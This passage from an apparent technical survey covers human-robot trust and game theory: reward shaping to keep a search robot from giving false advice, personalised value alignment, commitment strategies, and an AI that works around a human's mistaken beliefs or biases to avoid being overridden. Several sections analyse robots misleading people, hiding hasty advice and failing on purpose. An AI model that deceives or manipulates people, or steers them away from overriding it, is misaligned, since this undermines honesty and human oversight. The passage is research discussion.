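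Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this potential-based shaping and traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping methods to rewards that did not have this form. Their aim was to help a learning agent find a good policy sooner, by giving it hints along the way, without changing which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the short argument for why it works. Along any path through the states, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

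$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the game goes on. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can affect the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

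Apart from rescaling the whole reward, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward for transitions that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every MDP. A designer who uses any other bonus needs to know more about the task to be sure that the bonus doesn't change the optimal policies.

In a game that never ends, potential-based shaping has no performance loss because it doesn't change the optimal policy. This is a problem for a designer who wants to stop a robot from misleading people, because a robot that misleads in $M$ will also mislead in $M'$, whatever potential the designer chooses.

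### What remains when the game ends

A search mission has a last site, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not disappear. Researchers who use shaping to speed up learning treat this term as a problem. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes it as a bias, since the final state depends on the policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual fix of setting the potential to zero in every terminal state.

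In 2023, Guo and colleagues instead used the remainder to change the robot's behaviour. Their theorem limits what the change can cost. Let the game last $N$ rounds, from $s_1$ to the final state $s_{N+1}$. For any policy $\pi$, the difference between its values in the two games is the expected sum of the shaping rewards:

$$V_{M'}^{\pi}(s_1)-V_M^{\pi}(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma^{n-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1})-\Phi(s_n)\big)\Big]$$

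Writing out the terms and collecting the positive and negative ones separately gives

$$=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_2)+\dots+\gamma^N\Phi(s_{N+1})\big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\Phi(s_1)+\gamma\,\Phi(s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_N)\big]$$

The terms for $s_2$ to $s_N$ occur in both brackets and cancel:

$$=\gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Phi(s_{N+1})]-\Phi(s_1)$$

The modified game is therefore the original game with a single bonus, $\gamma^N\Phi$, on the final state. The extra rewards along the way may help a robot that is still learning, but they make no difference to one that plans perfectly.

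Using this formula for both $\pi^*$ and $\pi'$ and subtracting removes the constant $\Phi(s_1)$:

$$L=\big[V_{M'}^{\pi^*}(s_1)-V_{M'}^{\pi'}(s_1)\big]+\gamma^N\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\big)$$

The expression in square brackets is zero or negative, because $\pi'$ is optimal in $M'$. Dropping it leaves

$$L\le\gamma^N\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\big)$$

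The robot never gives up more task value than it gains in final bonus. The loss stays within a limit $\varepsilon$ if the two expected final potentials differ by at most $\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, five rounds and a permitted loss of 1, they may differ by up to $1/0.9^5$, or about 1.69. With fifteen rounds, they may differ by up to about 4.86, because discounting makes a more distant bonus worth less at the start.

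Checking this condition directly requires $\pi'$, and a designer who has already computed $\pi'$ can just measure the loss. A more useful result is the corollary that the loss is within the limit if the highest final potential that $\pi'$ could reach exceeds the lowest that $\pi^*$ could reach by at most $\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon$. A designer can ensure this before solving either game by limiting the range of $\Phi$ over all possible final states.

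### Choosing the trust potential

In the Beta model, the possible final states are easy to list. If $K$ of the robot's $N$ recommendations prove right, the mission ends with $\alpha_1 + w^sK$ and $\beta_1 + w^f(N-K)$. Guo and colleagues chose a linear potential, $\Phi = a\alpha + b\beta$, so each additional success changes the final potential by $aw^s - bw^f$. They then looked for the values of $a$ and $b$ that most strongly favour a success over a failure without breaking the limit:

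$$\max_{a,b}\; aw^s-bw^f \quad\text{subject to}\quad -\frac{\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon}{N}\le aw^s-bw^f\le\frac{\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon}{N}$$

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast general methods exist. Here nobody needs them, because the quantity to maximise is also the one with the limit, and the answer is the limit itself. Many pairs $(a,b)$ achieve it. Guo and colleagues set $b = 0$, which gives $a = \gamma^{-N}\varepsilon/(Nw^s)$ and the shaping reward

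$$R^t=\frac{\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon}{Nw^s}\,(\gamma\alpha'-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha'$ is the value of $\alpha$ after the round. Putting this potential into the formula for the final bonus gives a much simpler description of the modified game. Apart from a constant, the bonus is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{K}{N}$$

The robot earns its ordinary reward plus $\varepsilon$ times the share of its recommendations that prove correct. In a 15-site mission with $\varepsilon = 30$, each correct recommendation adds 2 to the robot's value at the start of the mission, whichever site it concerns. Because of discounting, the same bonus is worth 8.7 when valued at the last site. The 2021 bonus, by contrast, was largest at the start and close to zero by the end.

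Guo and colleagues mention that a potential could serve other goals. For example, it could calibrate trust by rewarding movement towards a target such as the robot's true reliability. A robot with that reward would also have a reason to lower excessive trust.

They tested the linear potential in the search mission with a contrary human, using their usual weights of 1 on health and 0.2 on time. At the first site, the robot estimates the danger at 0.06, so the honest advice is to go in without gear. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the robot switches to false advice at a trust level of about one half, as before. With $\varepsilon = 30$, it is honest over a wider range of initial trust, and with $\varepsilon = 300$ it is honest in most cases. The task loss stayed within $\varepsilon$ throughout.

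A one-site version of the mission shows how the bonus works. At a danger of 0.06, the expected cost is 50.7 with gear and 12.2 without. If trust is $\hat t$, false advice lowers the expected cost by $38.4(1-2\hat t)$ compared with honest advice. Honest advice proves right with probability 0.94 and false advice with probability 0.06, so honest advice earns $0.88\,\varepsilon$ more in expected bonus. Honest advice is therefore best whenever trust is above 0.16 if $\varepsilon = 30$, and at every level of trust if $\varepsilon = 300$.

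Guo and colleagues found that with $\varepsilon = 300$ the value in $M'$ was higher when trust started low. They suggest that low-trust states may offer more opportunity to earn the shaping reward. The formula suggests a simpler cause, the constant $-\Phi(s_1)$, which is larger in magnitude for a human with more good experience. In a 15-site mission with $w^s = 10$, one extra success before the start lowers the value in $M'$ by about 77. The robot cannot change this constant, so it does not affect which policy is best.

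A limit of 300 is also a weak guarantee, because the whole discounted cost of a 15-site mission is only about 400 at the 2021 simulation's average of 51 per site. The guarantee is informative for small values of $\varepsilon$, where behaviour also changes less.

### Does the robot become more trustworthy?

The theorem limits the performance loss but does not guarantee a gain in trust. Since $L$ cannot be negative, the last inequality implies that the expected final potential never falls, so on average the robot's recommendations are right at least as often as before, though possibly no more often. In the one-site example with trust at 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 30$, false advice saves 30.7 and honest advice earns a bonus of only 26.4, so the robot continues to mislead, with no performance loss and no gain in trust. The results reported for the 2023 simulation are the robot's first recommendation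 and its values in the two games, not how much trust the human had by the end.

The bonus also rewards advice for proving right, which is different from being honest. At a danger of exactly 0.5, both recommendations are equally likely to prove right, so no value of $\varepsilon$ will stop the robot from misleading a contrary human. The bonus can also make the advice worse. With the illustrative weights of 10 on health and 1 on time, advising gear at the first site of the earlier two-site example lowers the immediate expected cost by 45, but "no gear" is 40 percentage points more likely to prove right. A bonus of more than 113 for each correct recommendation would therefore lead the robot to advise against gear that is worth wearing, even with no later sites to consider. The simulation's weights mostly avoid this conflict.

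The most restrictive assumption is that the human responds the same way in both games. The proof compares two policies against one response function $f$. But a contrary human might stop doing the opposite once the robot becomes honest. The value of $\pi'$ would then depend on a new response function, which the theorem does not cover. The change could help or harm the team. The 2021 results suggest how large an error a wrong $f$ can cause. When a robot planned for a contrary human but met one who ignored distrusted advice, the team lost 98 more than it did with a robot that had the right model, over three times a permitted loss of 30.

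Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a potential that does not meet it may still cause little loss, and that they tried only linear potentials.

### The whole trade-off curve

Guo and colleagues present shaping as an alternative to computing the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy gives more trust without losing task value. They argue that the front takes a lot of computation and that somebody must then choose a policy from it. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies such problems, representing the rewards as a vector with one component for each goal. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) examines reward shaping in that setting.

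The two approaches are closer than this suggests. Because the final bonus is $\varepsilon K/N$, the robot in $M'$ maximises

$$V_M^{\pi}(s_1)+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[K/N]$$

which is a weighted sum of task value and the expected share of correct advice. Its solution is a point on the trade-off curve between those two quantities, and solving $M'$ for many values of $\varepsilon$ traces out much of the curve. In the search mission, with only 120 trust states, this would take little computation.

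Tracing the curve has an advantage over the shaping method, where $\varepsilon$ is both the most reward the designer is willing to lose and the weight on correct advice. These two uses can conflict. Suppose a one-site mission has a danger of 0.4 and a contrary human with trust of 0.33. With the simulation's weights, honest advice yields 2.3 less reward than false advice. A designer willing to lose 5 would accept that loss. But honest advice is only 0.2 more likely to prove right, so with $\varepsilon = 5$ it adds just 1 to the expected bonus, and the robot gives false advice. The robot becomes honest only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 11.6. The guarantee holds here but is too cautious, whereas the curve would show the designer that honest advice loses only 2.3.

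The evidence for the shaping method comes from simulation. Later experiments with people have tested other ways of balancing trust and performance. The successful policy in *When To Seek Help*, for example, was designed for team performance and treated trust as a hidden part of the state.

The lane-merging study by Mun and colleagues in 2026 is closer to the problem of two objectives. Their planner first excludes any manoeuvre that risks a collision or a failed merge beyond a set threshold. Among those that remain, it minimises

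$$\beta\, C_{\text{influence}}+(1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

where $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\beta$ of the Beta model. The influence cost favours unpredictable, assertive driving, and the trust cost favours transparent, accommodating driving. One version of the robot used only the trust cost and another only the influence cost. A third switched to influence when it had succeeded in fewer than 60 per cent of the last five merges, or when its estimate of the driver's belief that it would yield rose above 0.7.

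On a seven-point scale, the 30 participants gave the trust-only robot a median trust rating of 5, the switching robot 3 and the influence-only robot 2. The switching robot got drivers to yield about as well as the influence-only robot, and both did better than the trust-only robot. However, participants found the switching robot harder to anticipate than the trust-only robot, with a median of 4 compared with 6. The results support the general idea of protecting the task first and then seeking trust among the options that remain, but not the particular potential used in the search mission, because these drivers trusted predictable driving and then took advantage of it.

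### Adopting the human's own trade-offs

So far, the modified reward has added a term to a task reward that the human and robot share. But people differ in how they weigh health against time, and a robot whose weights differ from a person's will seem reckless or timid to that person. Another way to change the robot's reward is to replace its weights with the human's.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) tested this with people in a simulated town. At each of 40 sites, the robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle before searching. Deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. The robot estimated each participant's weight on health from their choices, using Bayes' rule and the earlier formula for accepting advice, $\hat t+(1-\hat t)\,p_a$. In this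 formula, the chance $p_a$ of choosing the recommended action unprompted depends on the person's weights.

For example, suppose the robot thinks a participant is equally likely to be cautious or hurried, and recommends going in unprotected. Without advice, a cautious person would do this 10 per cent of the time and a hurried one 90 per cent. If trust is 0.5, a refusal raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the person is cautious from 50 to 90 per cent. An acceptance lowers it only to 37 per cent, because a cautious person might have accepted out of trust.

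Each participant worked with three robots:

- The *non-learner* assumed that the human had the same weights as itself.
- The *non-adaptive learner* estimated the human's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but optimised its own fixed reward.
- The *adaptive learner* made the same estimates and also adopted them as its reward.

The two learners form a pair like $M$ and $M'$, since they model the human the same way and differ only in the reward they optimise.

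In an experiment with 30 students, the robots started with a good estimate of typical weights, taken from an earlier study. Average trust was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72 for the three robots, in the order above, and team performance did not differ significantly between them. Participants were slightly less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner, perhaps because its changing advice was harder to predict.

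In another experiment, with 24 students, the robots started with no idea of the typical weights. The results now differed sharply:

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were significant, but those in performance were not. Knowing the human's weights did little to increase trust unless the robot also acted on them. Even then, trust was no higher than in the experiment where all the robots had started with good weights, which suggests that adaptation mostly made up for bad starting weights.

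In their 2024 chapter on the same 24 students, Bhat and colleagues explain why more trust did not improve performance. Participants could see the estimated danger and usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices with all three robots. The adaptive learner earned trust by recommending what they would have done anyway, which made the task less tiring but could not improve their decisions.

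Whether adopting the human's weights reduces performance depends on whose reward defines the original game. If it is the human's, the robot's fixed weights were wrong. But for a commander who cares about finishing on time, an extremely cautious searcher may have the wrong weights, and a robot that copies them will slow the mission. Bhat and colleagues warn that full alignment with a very risk-averse person could reduce both performance and trust, because most of the precautions would prove unnecessary. They suggest a compromise between the two sets of weights but have not tested one.

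### The smallest change that installs an equilibrium

With both trust bonuses and personalised weights, the robot's reward changes but the human's response is treated as fixed. If the human instead chooses a best response, a designer must consider which equilibrium the new rewards will produce. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, look for the smallest change to the rewards of a zero-sum game that makes a chosen pair of policies its only equilibrium.

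Uniqueness matters because players might otherwise settle on some other equilibrium. For a game with a single move each, Wu and colleagues give an exact test for uniqueness. Against the opponent's policy, every action the chosen policy uses must do equally well, and every other action must do strictly worse. A certain matrix built from the rewards must also have an inverse, which rules out other ways of mixing the same actions. In a Markov game, the test must hold in every state and round, with the value of later play included in the rewards.

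Such a change is possible only if both players use the same number of actions in each state. A designer therefore cannot create a unique equilibrium in which one player randomises between two actions while the other always takes the same action. The equilibrium's value must also be achievable with rewards within the permitted limits.

The algorithm first drops the matrix condition and solves the remaining problem, which has only linear constraints. It then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, which preserves the chosen equilibrium and makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. In one test, the algorithm altered a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors whose optimal strategy is to choose two of the actions a third of the time each and the other three a ninth of the time each. Changing the payoff for one pairing of actions from 1 to 3 makes it optimal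 to choose all five equally often, which is far easier for people to remember.

The smallest change to the rewards depends on how the designer measures size. One measure adds up all the changes to the reward table. Another counts only changes to rewards that the players will receive once they reach the new equilibrium, so a change that affects only what would happen if a player deviated counts as zero.

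The simultaneous cleaning game shows how this could work between a robot and a person, although its rewards are not opposed and the theorem does not cover it. The game had one equilibrium in which the robot docks and the person plugs it in, and another in which the robot does not dock and the person does not come. Suppose the designer gives the robot 1.1 for each step it waits at the dock in vain, slightly more than the 1 it earns by cleaning slowly. Docking is then the robot's best choice when its battery is low, however often the person comes. The person's best response is to come every time, so the robot never collects the 1.1, and the second equilibrium disappears.

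Here, changing only the robot's reward leaves the person worse off, since they preferred mutual neglect. The designer loses nothing, and the robot never receives the changed reward. Wu and colleagues note that a malicious designer could use their method as easily as a benevolent one.

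## When the human adapts to the robot's policy

Most of the calculations so far keep the human response function fixed, but people who notice that a robot has become more or less careful will probably treat its advice differently. The robot then has to choose a policy partly for how that policy will change people's responses.

### Careful or hasty advice

Suppose the robot in the search mission can either scan a site thoroughly before giving advice or take a quick look. The human hears the recommendation but cannot tell which the robot did, and either follows the advice or checks the site first. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the robot's listed first.

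| | Human checks | Human follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty advice | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Careful advice | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The robot earns 1 more by giving hasty advice than careful advice, whatever the human does. A human who knows these payoffs therefore expects hasty advice and checks it. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the robot 2 and the human 1. If the robot can commit to careful advice, the human does best to follow it, which gives the robot 3 and the human still 1.

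Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, analyses the same game with each of the leader's payoffs reduced by one, and points out that a promise alone would not work. After promising careful advice, the robot would still gain by being hasty, and the human would foresee this and check. The robot needs something that binds it, such as fixed software that an inspector can examine.

The robot can do better still by committing to a mixture of careful and hasty advice. If it gives careful advice with probability $p$, following is worth $p$ to the human and checking is worth $1-p$, so the human follows whenever $p$ is above one half. The robot then earns $4-p$, which is 3.49 at $p = 0.51$. But the human gets 0.51, about half what they got when the robot could not commit. The mixture works only because the human cannot see which kind of advice they received. If the robot tossed a coin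 and announced the result, the human would check the hasty advice, and the robot would average 2.5.

### The helper-AI problem

Commitment can also be useful when both sides want the same thing but the human is wrong about how the world works. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, call this the helper-AI problem. The AI and the human share a reward $\rho(s)$, but the AI has the correct transition probabilities $\mu_1$ and the human believes in different ones, $\mu_2$. They therefore expect different totals from the same pair of policies:

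$$u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho(s_t)\Big]$$

The AI commits to a policy $\pi_1$, and the human replies with the policy that maximises $u_2$. The AI looks for the $\pi_1$ that maximises $u_1$, given the human's reply to it.

For example, a self-driving car can choose between three lanes, and its driver overestimates the risk of an accident. These values are invented:

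| Lane | True value | Value in the driver's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 |
| Slow | 5 | 7 |

The driver can override the car and move to the slow lane, with an effort penalty of 2. The driver values overriding at 5. If the car chooses the fast lane, the driver overrides it, and the true result is 3. If the car does what the driver wants, the result is 5. The best single choice is the medium lane, which the driver tolerates and which is worth 8. If the driver has to decide before seeing which lane the car will take, the car can raise the average to almost 8.5 by committing to use the fast lane on just under a quarter of trips.

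Dimitrakakis and colleagues compute such policies by working backwards from the last step. In each state, for each action the human could take, the algorithm uses a linear program to find the AI's best mixture of actions that would lead the human to take it. It keeps the best of these mixtures, then updates one value function with the true probabilities and another with the human's. The careful-or-hasty game would need two programs. The best mixture that makes the human follow is half careful and half hasty, worth 3.5 if the human resolves the tie in the robot's favour. The best that makes the human check is always hasty, worth 2.

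They tested the method in two simulations where the human could override the AI for a penalty. In one, the human overestimated the risk of a motorway accident by a factor of up to 50. In the other, the human and the AI had to find food and keep a shelter standing. An AI that knew the human's mistaken model did considerably better than one that assumed the human's model was correct. When the penalty was small, the AI that assumed a correct model did worse than one that acted on the human's mistaken beliefs, as in the lane example. Allowing the AI to randomise helped slightly.

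A bound on the loss from ignoring the human's error is much less informative than these simulations. The loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where the norm is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for any state and pair of actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the simulations' discount factor of 0.95, no policy can earn more than 20. The bound exceeds 20 as soon as the human assigns more than 1.3 percentage points of probability to the wrong outcome.

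The human in this model never learns, so the AI can only work around the error. In the lane example, correcting it would raise the value of each trip from 8 to 10. If the time and annoyance of an explanation reduce the total value by 5, and it convinces the driver half the time, explaining is worthwhile when more than five trips remain. Correction is therefore better when the error loses a lot of value, the human learns easily and the two will work together for a long time. The model also leaves out an advantage of explaining, which is that it gives the driver a chance to notice if the AI's own estimate of the risk is wrong. A policy designed to avoid overrides does not.

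Some errors do not come from false beliefs. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes a person who asks a car to drive to a vegan restaurant but takes over when it passes a doughnut shop, and regrets it afterwards. Telling this person about doughnuts would probably not help. The car can instead avoid the shop by taking a route that is two steps longer, if the person does not think saving two steps is worth the effort of overriding it. In the paper's simulations, the AI starts without knowing the person's bias and infers it from when they override. There is also a trade-off in tasks where neither side sees everything, because the human accepts the AI's actions only if the two hold similar enough beliefs about the situation, but bringing those beliefs together can itself have drawbacks.

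### Commitments over many steps

In a one-step game, the robot can easily compute its best commitment by solving one linear program for each human action. In a game with several steps, the human's choice now can depend on what the robot has committed to do later. The current state then no longer contains everything needed to choose the best action, so the Bellman equation fails.

A small addition to the careful-or-hasty game shows why. Suppose the human must first decide whether to bring the robot along. Bringing it lowers their payoff by 0.8, and leaving it behind gives both nothing. In the advice stage alone, the robot's best commitment is still to be careful about half the time, but that gives the human only about 0.5, so they would leave the robot behind. If the robot commits in advance to being careful slightly more than 80 per cent of the time, the human will bring it, and the robot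 gets almost 3.2. Once it is there, however, it would do better to return to one half. An algorithm that solves the last step first will choose one half and never find the better commitment.

The backward method of Dimitrakakis and colleagues has this limitation, so its policies are only approximately optimal. They cite earlier work by Letchford and colleagues showing that finding the exact best commitment in a multi-step game is NP-hard. This means that an efficient general algorithm for it could also be used to efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

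Another approach is to let the robot learn a commitment by trial and error. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, do this by making the follower's learning part of the leader's environment. Each training episode has two phases:

1. A simulated follower learns how to respond by repeatedly querying what the leader would do in various situations. The leader earns nothing.
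2. The follower's policy stays fixed while the two play the game, and the leader earns its reward.

The leader must act the same way in the same situation in both phases. Otherwise it could behave well while the follower was learning and then switch. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, with this restriction, the best policy in the combined problem is the best commitment against that kind of learner. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this policy. They also show that training only on the rewarded phase can make the leader worse, because it ignores how the leader's actions affect what the follower learns. In a simulated online marketplace, sellers' pricing algorithms adapted to a platform's rules for displaying their products. The learned rules left consumers 8.4 per cent better off than the best fixed price cap.

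### Why equilibria are hard to compute

A designer who expects neither side to commit might look for a Nash equilibrium instead. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each policy depends only on the current state and is a best response from every state. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* that finding even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-complete.

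PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may take extremely long to find. The standard example uses a network of up to $2^n$ points connected into separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends. Each step along a path is easy to compute, but with $n = 100$ the path could have around $10^{30}$ steps. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all the others.

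One half of the proof is short, because a Markov game with a single state and a discount factor of zero is a one-step game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-step game was already known to be PPAD-complete, even with two players. The harder half shows that the problem is still in PPAD when the game has more states. Deng and colleagues define a function that takes every player's policy and shifts probability towards actions that would do better. The equilibria are exactly the policies that this function leaves unchanged, and a search along a path can find an approximate equilibrium.

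The result means that no general algorithm can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt. It is therefore also unlikely that a person and a robot will always settle quickly into an equilibrium, because simulating them would then be a fast way to find one.

It does not rule out fast methods for some kinds of game, such as those with opposed rewards, or for games small enough to search. It also does not cover weaker forms of equilibrium. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) describes algorithms that learn *correlated* equilibria, in which a shared signal suggests an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring it, if the policies may change over time. A robot that can commit does not need such a signal. *On the commitment value and commitment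 optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) states that, in a one-step game, the leader's highest payoff from commitment is at least as large as its highest payoff in any correlated equilibrium.

In a game without a fixed end, equilibria remain hard to find even if the robot moves first. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-hard even when two players have perfect information, if each must use the same rule for choosing actions at every step. In a mission with a last site, the players can work backwards from that site and use a different rule at each one.

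These results are about finding any equilibrium, but a designer usually wants a good one. Conitzer notes that even in a one-step game, deciding whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold is NP-complete.

### People who see little and learn gradually

Real people see only some of a robot's actions and rarely calculate a best response, so they fall short of what the commitment model assumes.

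Suppose the human in the careful-or-hasty game finds out whether each of ten earlier recommendations was careful, and follows the robot from then on only if at least six were. A robot that is careful 51 per cent of the time passes this test only 40 per cent of the time and then earns 2.3 on average, counting both passes and failures. One that is careful 80 per cent of the time passes 97 per cent of the time and earns 3.13, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always being careful. Commitment still earns the robot much more than the equilibrium payoff of 2, but the robot can no longer be hasty half the time. The human's average payoff is 0.78 instead of 0.51, so imprecise observation benefits them here. The method of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can handle such people, because it does not require the follower's learning rule to lead to a best response.

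Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, model a human who learns gradually what a robot can do. The two clear a table, and the payoff is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

| | Human clears cups | Also moves bin | Also moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot takes nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
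| Robot takes both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot may knock a bin off the table, and it cannot lift the farther bottle when the bottle is full of water. The human knows neither fact and at first only clears the cups. Each time the robot tries an action and fails, the human learns the best reply to that action with probability $\alpha$, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions. The robot therefore has a reason to fail on purpose, to show the human a limit it really has. In the previous example of deliberate failure, the robot dropped bottles it could have carried.

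The model also shows when correcting a human is better than working around their error. The table below gives the expected total payoff when $\alpha = 0.9$ and the robot takes the same action every round.

| Number of rounds | Does nothing | Takes nearest bottle | Takes both bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

With one or two rounds, the robot should do nothing. With three, it should try both bottles and let the human learn from the failure, unless the human learns too slowly. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.63, doing nothing is still better.

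If the robot can tell what the human has learned, the best policy is easy to compute. Once a robot following the optimal policy has tried an action and the human has learned the right reply to it, the robot should repeat that action for the rest of the task. If the robot has to infer what the human knows, the number of states is $3^m$ for $m$ robot actions, or 59,049 for ten.

In an experiment with 60 people and three rounds, Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot, which modelled learning as gradual, with one that assumed a single lesson would teach the human everything. The second robot began with the nearest bottle, because failing there lost less reward, and then tried both. Six of the ten participants whom it could not question between rounds had not realised that the farther bottle needed emptying. The robot with the gradual model earned 42 per cent more on average, and 52 per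 cent more when the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do next. However, its model overestimated how quickly people would learn. It predicted that 90 per cent would give the right reply in the round after the robot's first failure, but 73 per cent did, though all of them did by the third round.

People also value outcomes differently from a standard best responder. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* models the human with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. It measures each outcome $o$ as a gain or loss from a reference point $r$:

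$$v(o)=\begin{cases}(o-r)^{0.88} & \text{if } o\ge r\\ -2.25\,(r-o)^{0.88} & \text{if } o<r\end{cases}$$

Losses therefore count more than twice as much as equal gains. In this theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

If the human's payoffs in the careful-or-hasty game are changed so that checking is always worth 0, following careful advice gains 1 and following hasty advice loses 1, a standard best responder still follows advice when more than half of it is careful. With the paper's typical parameter values and a reference point of 0, a biased human follows only when at least about 79 per cent is careful. The robot can still earn about 3.2 by committing, so the bias changes the best commitment, but committing remains worthwhile.

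Equilibrium is more fragile. In one game in the paper, ordinary players have an equilibrium in which both randomise, but players who follow prospect theory have none, because they may prefer either of two actions to a mixture of them. They have an equilibrium if the probabilities describe what each player expects the other to do, but the chance that the second player chooses their first action is then about 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary players.

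Simulations in the paper paired a learning AI with humans of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, every pairing with an AI settled close to mutual betrayal, as it would with ordinary players. The paper presents the model as a framework for analysis, not a prediction of how people will behave.

### How fast the robot adapts

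When both sides adjust to each other, their relative speed can decide which of them leads. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people recruited online. Participants moved a cursor to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's size was their cost, which depended on the cursor's position $h$ and on a hidden AI action $m$. The AI kept adjusting its action to lower its own cost, at one of five speeds. The researchers chose the costs so that the human's position would be $-0.25$ in the Nash equilibrium and $+0.25$ if the human led and the AI gave its best response.

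With a slow AI, participants ended up near the Nash position. As the AI became faster, they moved towards the position of a leader, and their costs fell. The likely reason is that people find out what a small movement does by trying it. If the AI barely reacts, they notice only the direct effect on their cost $c_H$. If it reacts at once, they also notice the effect of its reply:

$$\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h}\quad\text{with a slow AI,}\qquad \frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h}+\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial m}\,\frac{dm}{dh}\quad\text{with a fast one}$$

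The participants did not need to know the AI's policy, or even think about another player, to gain a leader's advantage. This supports using equilibria to predict the behavior of people who learn only by trial and error, at least in a simple task with immediate feedback. Each version of the game had 30 participants, and each trial lasted 25 seconds.

In another version, the screen showed the costs of nearby cursor positions, calculated as if the AI would stay where it was, and participants then moved closer to the Nash position. This display showed only the direct effect of moving, and with a fast AI it was out of date as soon as participants moved.

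A robot that adapts instantly therefore lets the human lead, which may be what a designer wants from an assistant. But people can also exploit such a robot. In the merging experiment by Mun and colleagues, drivers learned to block a robot car that always yielded. In the cursor experiment, when participants saw only their current cost, the AI did best by adapting at an intermediate speed.

### When help changes what the human does next

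A person who gets useful help may also start doing something else. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) gives the example of a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette. A robot that learned from recordings of the old breakfasts will not have the vegetables ready. The person's values haven't changed, but the help has changed which goal is worth pursuing.

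Let $H(\pi)$ be the goals the person adopts when the robot follows policy $\pi$, and let $V(\pi, g)$ be the value of that policy when the person has goals $g$. Patel and Chernova compare the best policy for the recorded goals, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, with the best policy overall:

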